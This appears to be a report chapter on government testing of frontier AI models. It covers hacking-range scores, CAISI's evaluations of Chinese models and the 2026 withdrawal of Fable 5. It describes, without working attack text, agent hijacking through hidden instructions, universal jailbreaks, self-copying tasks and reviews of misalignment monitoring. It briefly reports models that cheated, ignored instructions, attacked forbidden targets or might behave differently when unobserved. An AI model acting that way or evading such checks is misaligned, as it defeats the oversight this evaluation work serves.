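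Comparisons between models are also uncertain with so few attempts. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older one in 3 of 10. If the two were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, which the older one never did.

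A run of clean tests can reassure people more than it should. Suppose testers give Kestrel, the imaginary model that hacks simulated networks, 20 chances to go outside the limits of an exercise, and it never does. The probability of 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^20, where *p* is the model's true rate of misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in 13.9% of runs, or nearly one in seven, therefore has a 5% chance of passing. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean runs.

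The main obstacle to running more attempts is probably staff time, not computing. At $50 each, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, 300 runs would come to $15,000. Paying staff to read 300 long transcripts for signs of cheating would probably cost much more. The institute has released a tool that adds runs where a result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise, or at least stable, which should help a small staff.

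These intervals cover only repeated attempts at the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are good evidence that it would break into Zero Energy on a thirteenth attempt, but much weaker evidence that it could break into a hospital's network, which has different software and may be monitored. Testing it on more ranges, rather than repeating attempts on the same one, would strengthen that evidence.

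### One score from three standpoints

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. A bank's engineers can use a model to find and repair a weakness, a criminal can use the same model to steal from the bank, and an intelligence agency can use it against a foreign government. The institute calls these abilities "dual use". It cannot build a test that measures only their harmless uses, because finding a flaw takes the same steps whatever someone then decides to do with it.

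Mythos Preview's first score, 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, would mean something different to officials with each of the three aims.

An official concerned with safety assurance would treat the score as a measure of how much harm the model could do without safeguards. They would still need to know how well the safeguards hold and whether the model ever attacks without being asked. A score of 0 of 10 would have been more useful to them, though the true rate could still be as high as 26% by the one-in-twenty standard used for Kestrel.

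For national security, it matters most that an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Even if each attempt succeeds only about 7% of the time, the bottom of the interval, the chance is around half. So officials don't need a precise rate before warning the owners of weak networks. However, failed attempts on a real network might set off alarms.

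An official promoting domestic industry would notice that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. Its developer could use that to sell security services, and a minister could cite it as evidence of a national lead. But GPT-5.5 soon matched its score of 3 of 10, so the ranking is fragile. A bank buying the model to search for flaws would care more about reliability and false alarms, which the range does not measure.

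The test result is a better reason for urgent defensive work than for reassurance or advertising. Governments tend to get the most from a capability test when they use it to prepare, because they can start preparing before anyone knows how likely the harm is.

### Biology, chemistry and self-copying

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers areas beyond hacking, including laboratory science, autonomous behaviour and AI's influence on people. In 2024, models first matched the institute's PhD-holding experts on open-ended questions about biology and chemistry. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts on these questions and were up to 90% better at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed.

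Comparing a model with people is especially useful here because few officials can judge a raw score in chemistry. The comparison can also mislead, because a written test covers only the answers, and someone making a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The same improvement in troubleshooting would also be useful to a drug company.

The institute also gave models simplified versions of the tasks an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. The success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The models attempted each step separately in controlled conditions, so the results show growing ability, but not that any model would try to escape or could complete the whole sequence. The Trends Report identifies models mostly by their place in a trend, which makes it more useful for planning than for deciding about a particular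 product.

### Tests that led to repairs

Safeguard tests have produced the clearest practical benefit of government testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another weakness could have taken control of a user's session, and CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said the British institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse.

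Anthropic gave a similar account that month, saying that government testers had examined several versions of its safeguards and found one weakness serious enough that the company redesigned part of the system instead of patching it. Both companies had given the testers more than ordinary customers get, such as early versions of the safeguards and information about how they worked.

Both companies had an incentive to publicise these repairs. Their accounts show that testers found real faults and that the companies fixed them, but not how many faults remained.

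The time an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards is also an unstable measure of protection. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended systems, and automation can make expert hours much less of a barrier. Another of its studies, from October, found that removing hazardous material from the training data of biological models that anyone can download worked well at first, but further training could undo it. Testers therefore need to date their safeguard results and repeat the tests when attacks improve.

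### Nuclear weapons and secret knowledge

A company cannot easily check whether its model gives away nuclear secrets, because its staff are not allowed to know them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has this information. It began working with Anthropic in 2024 and spent about a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.

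The NNSA could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. The agency therefore wrote a list of warning signs that separated worrying questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's engineers to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into categories. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had correctly sorted 96% of the invented conversations used in early tests, and that it had begun using the classifier on real conversations.

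Invented conversations are easier to sort than real ones, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier raised some false alarms when news events led people to ask about nuclear weapons. The classifier protects only Anthropic's service, although the company said it would share the approach with other developers.

This is the strongest case for putting a security agency at the centre of a test, because no outside assessor without clearance could have written the list. Few other risks depend so heavily on state secrets. The government's secret knowledge also became a safeguard for ordinary users, which would not have happened if the test had ended in a classified report.

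### From capability to safety

METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment shows how much a capability test leaves out. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses eight claims to argue that the company's models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without being noticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed, and that Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong.

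A government's capability tests mainly help assess the first claim. To assess the others, a reviewer needs to know how the company trained the model, how it monitors the model in use, and whether the model behaves the same way when it does not detect that it is being tested. Anthropic listed that last point among its uncertainties.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to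 think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If the models were safe mostly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, they may not stay safe as they become more capable. Testers are also finding it harder to identify the limits of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results alone. Based on these results and other evidence, it judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. The British institute's longest hacking tasks had already become too easy for Mythos Preview. Testers who run out of hard tasks can still warn that a model is dangerous, but they can no longer show that it lacks the capabilities to be dangerous.

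Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. In November METR published a second review, of the section on AI systems that automate AI research, after seeing a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them does not clearly show what better access achieves. Still, the November reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning against its data, which government testers who receive only a model cannot do.

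## Testing foreign models

METR could examine Anthropic's data because the company allowed it to. CAISI has announced no such arrangement with any Chinese developer. But according to NIST's list of the centre's news, all six evaluations of named models that CAISI has published since June 2025 were of Chinese models.

CAISI began evaluating foreign models after the AI Action Plan directed it to. Its current mandate, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes assessing the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. There was also a practical reason to test DeepSeek's models, since downloads of them from model-sharing sites rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and the people downloading them had little independent information about them.

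Under an agreement, a developer hands over a model before release and officials report its faults privately. CAISI usually tests a Chinese model after release, using the weights (the numbers that make up the model) that the developer has posted online. Testers can run the model for as long as they like without asking permission, but they cannot see how the developer trained it or get access to its unreleased models. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, so the results mostly help buyers and defenders.

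### What CAISI found

The first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model tested. One American model also matched V3.1's performance for 35% less.

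The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as the leading American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

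CAISI also tested for political slant with 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates were more modest. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) put them at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, against 2% to 3% for American models.

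By July 2026, there had been four more evaluations. CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) then examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from another Beijing developer. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, examined the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| Chinese model and report date | American models compared | Capability tests | How the testers ran it | Result |
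|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 benchmarks | Not stated | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | On cloud servers that CAISI controlled | Similar to GPT-5, then about eight months old |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9 benchmarks | Downloaded weights on CAISI's cloud servers | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 at hacking |
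| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The best American models at hacking | 1 benchmark and 1 simulated network | Before the weights were public; the hosting set-up limited the tests | Reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 |

GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had nine months earlier. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, though custom-made attacks succeeded sooner than they did against the American models. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building an *exploit*, a working program that takes advantage of a software flaw, without saying that the purpose was criminal, and it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

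Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. In the exploit benchmark's 41 tasks, it never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and reported on 30 October that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026).

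### How far behind

CAISI expresses the gap between the two countries in months. Its method comes from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

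In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times better, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance. CAISI converts the gap to months by looking for when the leading American models were at the Chinese model's level.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five subjects | About 8 months |
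| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Chinese and American models' performance | 6% |

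The July assessment is CAISI's most recent comparison across several subjects. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes an independent estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which used a later Chinese model and different tests. Epoch AI still found a wider gap in hacking than CAISI did. If CAISI were exaggerating the American lead, an outside group would probably have found a smaller one. The AI Security Institute found that the gap, by its own measure, was smaller than in 2025, when it was between 6 and 10 months.

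Estimates in percentages make the US lead look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year before falling to 6%, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was reporting a gap of about 3%. These percentages depend heavily on which tests are averaged. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, a small difference because both were near the maximum score. On a private CAISI test that requires models to rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%, respectively.

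The trend may also have reversed. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months, as Chinese developers struggled with export controls on chips and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on another model's answers).

All these estimates compare publicly available models. CAISI has tested unreleased American models but cannot test unreleased Chinese ones, so nobody outside the two governments is likely to know the gap between the best models in each country's laboratories.

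The gap matters to security officials mainly because it shows roughly how long defenders have to prepare after an American company releases a capable model with safeguards, before anyone can download and alter a similar one. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the British institute drawing this conclusion. The institute also found that open-weight models were further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, which gives defenders a little more time against the most serious threat.

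### Whether the comparisons are fair

CAISI's 2025 finding on cost depended on the choice of one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5. CAISI matched the models by performance rather than size, as a buyer would want, but one cheap American model does not show that American models are generally cheaper.

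The 2026 test of V4 Pro had a clearer rule for choosing which American models to compare. CAISI ruled out those that were much weaker than V4 Pro or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI listed this among its main findings, which an agency interested only in promoting American products would not have done.

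The 2025 announcement gave less attention to how DeepSeek compared with American open-weight models. The study included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the main findings on capability compared DeepSeek with the best American model of any kind. CAISI's scores from December 2025 allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, losing only on the two that measured hacking, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers and cared only about performance had good reason to choose a Chinese one. The score tables for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no American open-weight model.

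Where a model is hosted matters most for the safeguard results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and never queried Z.ai's online service, which might have extra filters. It warned that results from the service could differ, especially on security and safeguards. The American models had the filters that ordinary customers get, so CAISI was comparing complete American services with a Chinese model alone. That comparison makes sense for a company that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself, and for anyone worried about hackers. But it cannot show whether Z.ai's customers are less protected, and it is weak evidence that Z.ai trained its model to refuse less.

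An attacker could also do better than CAISI's figures suggest. People can remove the trained refusals from an open-weight model, and CAISI did not test any models altered this way.

CAISI made some effort to keep its capability tests fair. It switched off the American models' filters for these tests and used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5% to 10%. It also reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own results to check that its set-up worked.

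DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. Each side chose its own benchmarks. CAISI says it picked its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of the nine used private questions that developers could not have trained on. Because the questions are private, DeepSeek and other outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

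Some users say the tests of Kimi K3 may have cut it off too early, because it needs more tokens than American models to do the same work and the tests limited it to 100 million. The British institute has conceded that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. However, American models also improve with more tokens, and tokens cost an attacker money, so a common limit is defensible. Small differences in scores deserve little weight in any case, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the exploit benchmark in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

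### Trade promotion or useful warning

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has done the most to make these evaluations look like advertising. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He responded similarly to the Kimi K3 assessment. His department, which includes CAISI, also promotes American exports.

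Chinese commentators make a broader accusation. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security published *Red Lines* (2026), which calls Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to American national security. The Chinese magazine 文化纵横 translated the report and added an introduction, which was republished in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The introduction argues that the supposed threats are used to lobby the American state to suppress China, and that American hawks do not want Chinese products to push their own out of the world market. This argument concerns motives and does not dispute any of CAISI's measurements.

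The think tank argues for testing partly because Chinese models are so cheap that many businesses will adopt them whatever the US government says. By its count, they cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American models on some platforms. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. CAISI took 22 days for GLM-5.2 and 34 for GLM-5.3. Three days would be enough to run standard benchmarks but not to read many transcripts, and a hasty report would be easier to dismiss as propaganda.

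Buyers do have a real need for this information. A bank choosing a model to read its customers' emails should know whether a stranger's email can take control of it. The slant results are useful too, since Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and a company that tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's.)

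Tests by others support CAISI's main conclusions about hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes it cheating. At Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its safeguard figures need an independent check more than Irregular's results do. Nobody appears to have independently repeated CAISI's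 2025 tests of political slant or hijacking.

### Is CAISI impartial?

Accurate results can still give a biased picture if a government looks for faults only in foreign products. Readers can check for this by asking whether the testing body applies the same protocol and publication rule to domestic and foreign models.

CAISI does fairly well on protocol, giving models from both countries the same capability tasks and budgets. Its safeguard tests are less even, for the reasons above. Its test for political slant is one-sided by design, because the questions measure agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. An American model can therefore get an excellent score while favouring the American government's view of every dispute.

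CAISI has failed to publish any of the 40-odd evaluations it has done under agreements with American developers as a report on a named model. In its public work, it uses American models as a standard and finds that Chinese models fall short of it. CAISI last published a full evaluation of an American model in 2024, under its old name and with its British counterpart.

CAISI could argue that developers would stop volunteering their models if it published the faults. That is a good reason to keep quiet about unreleased models and trade secrets, but not about models already on sale, which CAISI can reach through the same cloud services as any customer. For the GLM-5.2 report, it tested the safeguards of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their public versions, and it could have written them up at the same length. An American open-weight model would be even simpler to test, since CAISI could run it on its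 own servers, as it did GLM-5.2.

The UK AI Security Institute comes closer to passing a test of impartiality. It has published results for American and Chinese models by name, including GPT-6 Astra's attacks on forbidden targets, which OpenAI probably did not want publicized. But American models are also foreign to Britain, so an equally blunt report on a model from London-based Google DeepMind would be a harder test.

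## Deciding on release after a test

When CAISI finds a fault in a Chinese model whose weights are already public, it can do little except warn people. Officials have more options with an American model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can still fix it, hold it back, limit who uses it or switch it off. In June 2026 the Trump administration pushed Anthropic and then OpenAI to take most of these steps within two weeks.

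### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | Who decides in the United States | On what authority | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | The developer | No federal law requires approval | Fable 5, on 9 June |
| Fixes first | The developer, after hearing from testers | Company policy; testers can only advise | A new filter on Fable 5 before it returned |
| Delay | The developer, sometimes at officials' request | Executive Order 14409 invites a wait of up to 30 days | General release of GPT-5.6 |
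| Staged access | The developer, sometimes with officials approving the partners | Company policy, or the same order | Mythos Preview; GPT-5.6 |
| Withdrawal | The developer, or the Commerce Department | Export control law, on a disputed reading | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June |

Government testers do not make any of these decisions. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found a *universal jailbreak* for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden answers. It worked on every malicious hacking question that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute could report the jailbreak to OpenAI but could not make the company fix it before release. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a company to withdraw a model under the AI Act.

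*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes matching the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring. If a model gave wrongdoers moderate help, its developer would offer it to fewer customers and keep more detailed logs. A high-risk ability whose safeguards can be bypassed would justify temporary restrictions, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. American officials had no such scale in June, and their response shifted from one extreme to the other in about a day.

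### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

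Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused.

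At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the jailbreak. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

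Anthropic said that day that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it listed, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the capability was not unusual, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

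On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

The main technical change was a new classifier to screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown.

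Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, computing power for joint research and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. These promises cover much more than the flaw that Amazon found. Officials gained several things from the dispute that CAISI's voluntary agreements had never publicly guaranteed.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

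OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. The Information reported that on 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the model would go to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

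OpenAI had already tested the model heavily. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes how the company used its own models to search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. OpenAI had also hired outside experts to attack the safeguards. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch.

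The officials gave general reasons, saying they had security concerns and were still building their framework for testing new models. The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). General release followed on 9 July.

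Outsiders know much less about what OpenAI changed than they do about Fable 5. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). OpenAI did not reply to Nextgov's request for more information (*OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026), so it is unclear whether the company altered the models, their filters or only its plans for selling them. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether GPT-5.6 became safer during the 13 days.

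The two models may also have been treated differently for similar faults. Forkast noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly even though the UK AI Security Institute's findings suggested that the model's jailbreaks were potentially more severe than Fable 5's. A fair comparison would need both sets of findings, scored in the same way. Anthropic has proposed such a scoring method, based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A common score would have helped, though developers should not be the only ones to set it.

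### Trusted partners in practice

Developers were running their own programmes to give selected partners early access before the June order. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing in April, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber through a programme called Daybreak, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

By late June the government was helping to decide who got access. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared its partners' names with the government, but Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. In Anthropic's case, Lutnick attached the list of approved organisations to his own letter and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A power company that had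 built its defences around Mythos 5 could therefore have lost access again through no fault of its own.

Early access helps the public most when the partners make widely used software. If a browser maker finds and repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. A bank that finds a flaw in its own systems protects only itself and its customers, while other banks have to wait. About 20 partners might be enough to repair widely used software, but they are far too few to protect organisations that each have to check their own systems. Some of Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June, although people everywhere may depend on their software.

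Developers can keep offering different levels of access after general release. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue lets approved defenders use GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its hacking safeguards removed, and Daybreak Red gives vetted researchers specially trained models. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that one of those models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, helped find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Selling the same model with different safeguards makes release less of an all-or-nothing decision, but anyone who steals an approved user's password gets the version with fewer safeguards.

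### When giving access counts as an export

Lutnick's letter relied on a chain of legal reasoning that ends with a conversation between a chatbot and a foreigner:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive civilian goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item.
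2. An export does not have to leave the country. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt.
3. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation.
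4. Lutnick's letter treated the two Claude models as controlled technology, and treated letting someone use them as releasing that technology.
5. Every foreign user therefore needed a licence, whether they were in Toronto or Texas.

The deemed export rule and the private letters are well established. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The new claim was that using a model over the internet counts as releasing it.

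That claim is doubtful because a user sees only the answers, while the weights, design and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with cloud computing, which the department has treated as a service outside the rules. The department published opinions to that effect in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that members thought the department did not already have that power.

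The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code with enough work, yet the deemed export rule exempts finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot one.

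In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another legal route. He argued that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for carrying out a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. This argument would fit a ban on particular answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with cover letters and recipes. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The legal argument would then depend on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

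The letter was also much broader than the regulation it cited, which concerns military intelligence in a set list of countries. Canada is not a plausible target of that rule, but Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees there, lost access too. The company sued on 23 June, relying partly on the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, but in late July Rasser still considered the law unsettled.

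Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay came out after the letter was published and described its legal backing as "novel and uncertain". The later judgement seems better. Export law fits model weights well, because anyone who has the weights has the model, but it fits a hosted service badly.

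Commerce had a fairer way to use the same law. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could publish a control that defines worrying models by their technical features, so that every developer would know the limit. That would take longer than a letter, but it would not single out one company.

### The security case for acting

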